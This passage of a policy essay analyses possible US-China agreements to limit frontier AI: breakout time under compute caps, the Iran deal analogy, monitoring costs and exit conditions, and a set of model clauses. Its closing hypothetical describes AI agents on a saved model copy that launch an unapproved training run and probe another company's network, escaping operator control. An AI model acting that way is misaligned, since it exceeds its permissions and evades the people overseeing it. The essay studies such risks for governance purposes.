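The deal also had to limit Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, because enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, the highest level the deal allowed, already takes about two-thirds of the work needed for weapons grade. Iran could keep only 300 kilograms of this material, and it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia.

For AI, an H100 at 40 percent utilisation performs about 1.05 × 10²¹ FLOP a month. If a dangerous model needs C FLOP, the breakout time for the training run is:

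months = C ÷ (number of chips × 1.05 × 10²¹)

The table turns this round to show how many H100s a country could keep.

| Compute the dangerous model needs | Chips for a 6-month breakout | Chips for a 12-month breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 79,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.6 million | 790,000 |

A cap on training alone therefore provides very little breakout time. A country with a million H100s could obey a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for years, withdraw, and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. If training methods improve tenfold a year, each row's limits also have to fall to those of the row above after a year.

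### Secret and open breakouts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to deal with hidden chips and open withdrawal in Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, American and Chinese auditors would watch each other's data centres, and the two countries would jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The group expects investigators to find 98.5 percent of all chips, and calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

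That estimate depends heavily on how much computing a dangerous system takes. If one country held 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million frontier chips, it would have about 300,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly three months. The estimate of a decade is plausible only if a secret project needs far more than one such run, for instance because it also has to repeat years of experiments. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

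A country that quits openly can also use all its declared chips. Plan A's remedy, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to destroy the computing power added since the deal began. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two could build new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. This would lengthen breakout time, but it would also let each government cripple the other's economy in an unrelated quarrel.

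Breakout time can shrink even while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheated after one year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. A shorter breakout time requires more intensive monitoring, and in Gan's example, after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the governments gain from cooperating. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, breakout time starts at 4.4 months and the governments can't sustain a pause at all.

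Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is a good reason to limit chips as well as training, since in the model a fixed stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking. But in the example, enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable would still let 68 percent of attempts succeed. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than either government would pay for. Governments might tolerate a 68 percent success rate if they were only competing for advantage, but not if one success could lead to loss of control.

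### Where the Iran comparison fails

Unlike the enrichment needed for a bomb, the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model is unknown. If the true figure is a tenth of what negotiators assumed, a breakout they expected to take 12 months would take about five weeks.

AI also differs from enriched uranium in that a model close to the forbidden capability can help build the next one. Barnett and Scher therefore warn that breakout time could be very short, even with little computing power. They suggest that governments may have to delete their strongest models and go back to weaker ones. Inspectors could weigh the uranium Iran had left after it shipped the rest out, but they can't be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

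The Iran deal limited one country, which had no bomb. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would limit both countries, and the United States would start closer to the forbidden capability. For both to have the same breakout time, the United States would have to accept a tighter limit on chips than China, which no president could easily defend in the Senate.

A long breakout time did not keep the parties in the deal either. The United States left in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and by February 2023 a Pentagon official estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

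### How a limit ends

An agreement needs a way to loosen its limits as well as to enforce them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none defines when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means that a condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two are sovereignty, meaning that a government can still leave if it changes its mind, and precedent in earlier treaties. These are Finke's grades:

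| Condition for loosening or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
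| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years, while a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the governments can't agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. Training methods improve quickly, so the governments would have to revise the cap itself more often than every five years.

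With only two parties, this arrangement favours the one that wants to leave, because it can refuse to extend. The Iran deal addressed a similar problem by making the return of United Nations sanctions the default. If a party complained of a serious violation, sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. An AI limit could likewise continue for another year unless both governments agreed to relax it, though either could still withdraw.

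Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that the signatories could respond if an outsider started building one. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, during which the other signatories may ensure the departing country doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. In a two-country agreement the main worry is the departing rival, so it is best to add the notice period to the breakout time. If the rival stays bound during the notice period, four months' notice gives 16 months of warning when breakout takes 12 months, and five months when it takes one.

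### The capability question returns

Governments that choose a compute cap to avoid arguing about capabilities will have the same argument when they want to raise the cap. To raise it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, they need some reason to believe that the larger models will be safe. One possible condition Finke gives is that a model performs above a set level of capability and produces no harmful output when testers attack it.

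Such a test can be misleading. In research that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none made it produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Still, it is better to have this argument at the end, when governments want to loosen a compute cap, because an inconclusive test then leaves the cap in place, whereas under a capability trigger it may let the model keep running. However, a country that benefits from the freeze has a reason to find every test inconclusive. Finke points out that a limit defined by capability wouldn't need a loosening condition, because it would never restrict harmless models, but governments would then face the testing problem at the start.

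### Talk first, or build towards limits?

Few people expect the United States and China to agree to all four at once. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that they exchange information before they negotiate anything. Experts would meet regularly to compare how they test for a few dangers, such as hacking and weapons advice, and neither government would have to concede anything in return. The two governments might agree on red lines later, once they had regained some trust. The proposal is modeled on the Lima statement, in which each government announced a policy it wanted anyway.

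In July 2026, they thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later, the governments announced the incident channel without the red lines, so that caution was mostly justified.

MIRI describes a path that starts with steps almost as modest but leads to a halt. Both countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Next they set up secure channels, share some information about their strongest systems and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test verification together only after these steps. The path therefore begins with a ban on certain uses, adds something close to an emergency procedure and ends with a compute threshold. The presidents have already announced rough counterparts to the first two.

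The choice between these paths depends mainly on how much time is left. If building trust takes three years and capability doubles every four months, it doubles nine times before anyone discusses a limit. But a president who opposes "robust regulation" may refuse even an exchange of experts if its stated purpose is a halt. IFP, an American think tank, suggests using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. That seems the best compromise because neither government has to promise a limit and the slow technical work can start now.

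### The four clauses in one agreement

Plan A is weakest on what governments do between noticing a danger and retaliating. In its scenario, American regulators in 2031 want to ban a Chinese discovery, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees. *AI 2040*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments won't put their economies at each other's mercy without a procedure for settling disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even an unstructured arrangement would be better than the current situation, and invited better ideas.

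The four model clauses can supply much of that procedure if they have deadlines and defaults. The numbers are again only illustrations.

1. "Developers shall train AI systems with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only in declared data centres, after notice to the other party, and shall submit them for the agreed tests. Neither party shall permit training above 10²⁷ FLOP. Each party shall answer questions about a training run within five days."
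2. "Neither party shall permit an AI system to train another AI system unless a human has approved the run."
3. "A party that suspects that an AI system has escaped its operators' control shall warn the other within two hours and report in full within 24."
4. "If a system appears able to carry out AI research without human help, its use and training shall stop while both parties' institutes test it. If their pooled score passes the agreed level, the halt shall continue until both parties accept safeguards. The other party's strongest system shall take the same test within 30 days, with the same consequences."
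5. "This agreement lasts two years. A party may leave on four months' notice and remains bound until the notice ends."

Suppose a Chinese company tells American inspectors that it will train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation, the run should take 72 days. On day 100 the power meters still show a full load, so the US government asks why. The Chinese government replies within five days that the company has extended the run, which will pass 10²⁶ FLOP on day 145. The first clause now requires formal notice and tests.

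On day 120 an engineer finds an unapproved training job on a neighbouring cluster. Agents running on a saved copy of the new model started it, which breaches the second clause. The agents have also begun probing an American cloud company's network. Beijing sends a "possible" alert within two hours and confirms it the next day. The Americans block the agents' accounts and have some reason to believe the intrusion isn't a Chinese attack.

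The company stops the run, and each country's institute tests the latest saved copy on 380 fresh research tasks on a sealed computer. The agreed threshold is success on half the tasks. The Chinese institute measures 58 percent. The American institute measures 53 percent with a margin of error of 5 points, so its result alone would be inconclusive. The pooled score is 55.5 percent with a margin of about 3.5 points, which is above the threshold even at the low end of that range, so the halt continues. American companies can't simply use the time to pull ahead, because their strongest system must be given the same test.

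This depends on a supply of suitable research tasks that doesn't yet exist. Beijing could also claim that the model had memorised some of them, and the agreement provides no way to settle that claim.

The halt also provides no breakout time, the time needed to build a forbidden model, because this model is already built. If Beijing leaves the agreement, the company can restart the model on the day the notice period ends. The two governments could lock the parameters in a store that opens only with both countries' keys, but they could never be certain that nobody had kept a copy.

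If the company had stopped on day 72 as planned, the model might have been just as capable, but the first clause would not have required a test, so the agents' escape would have been the first sign of danger. The filter should therefore be well below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the governments could also require tests for any smaller model that does unusually well on public benchmarks.
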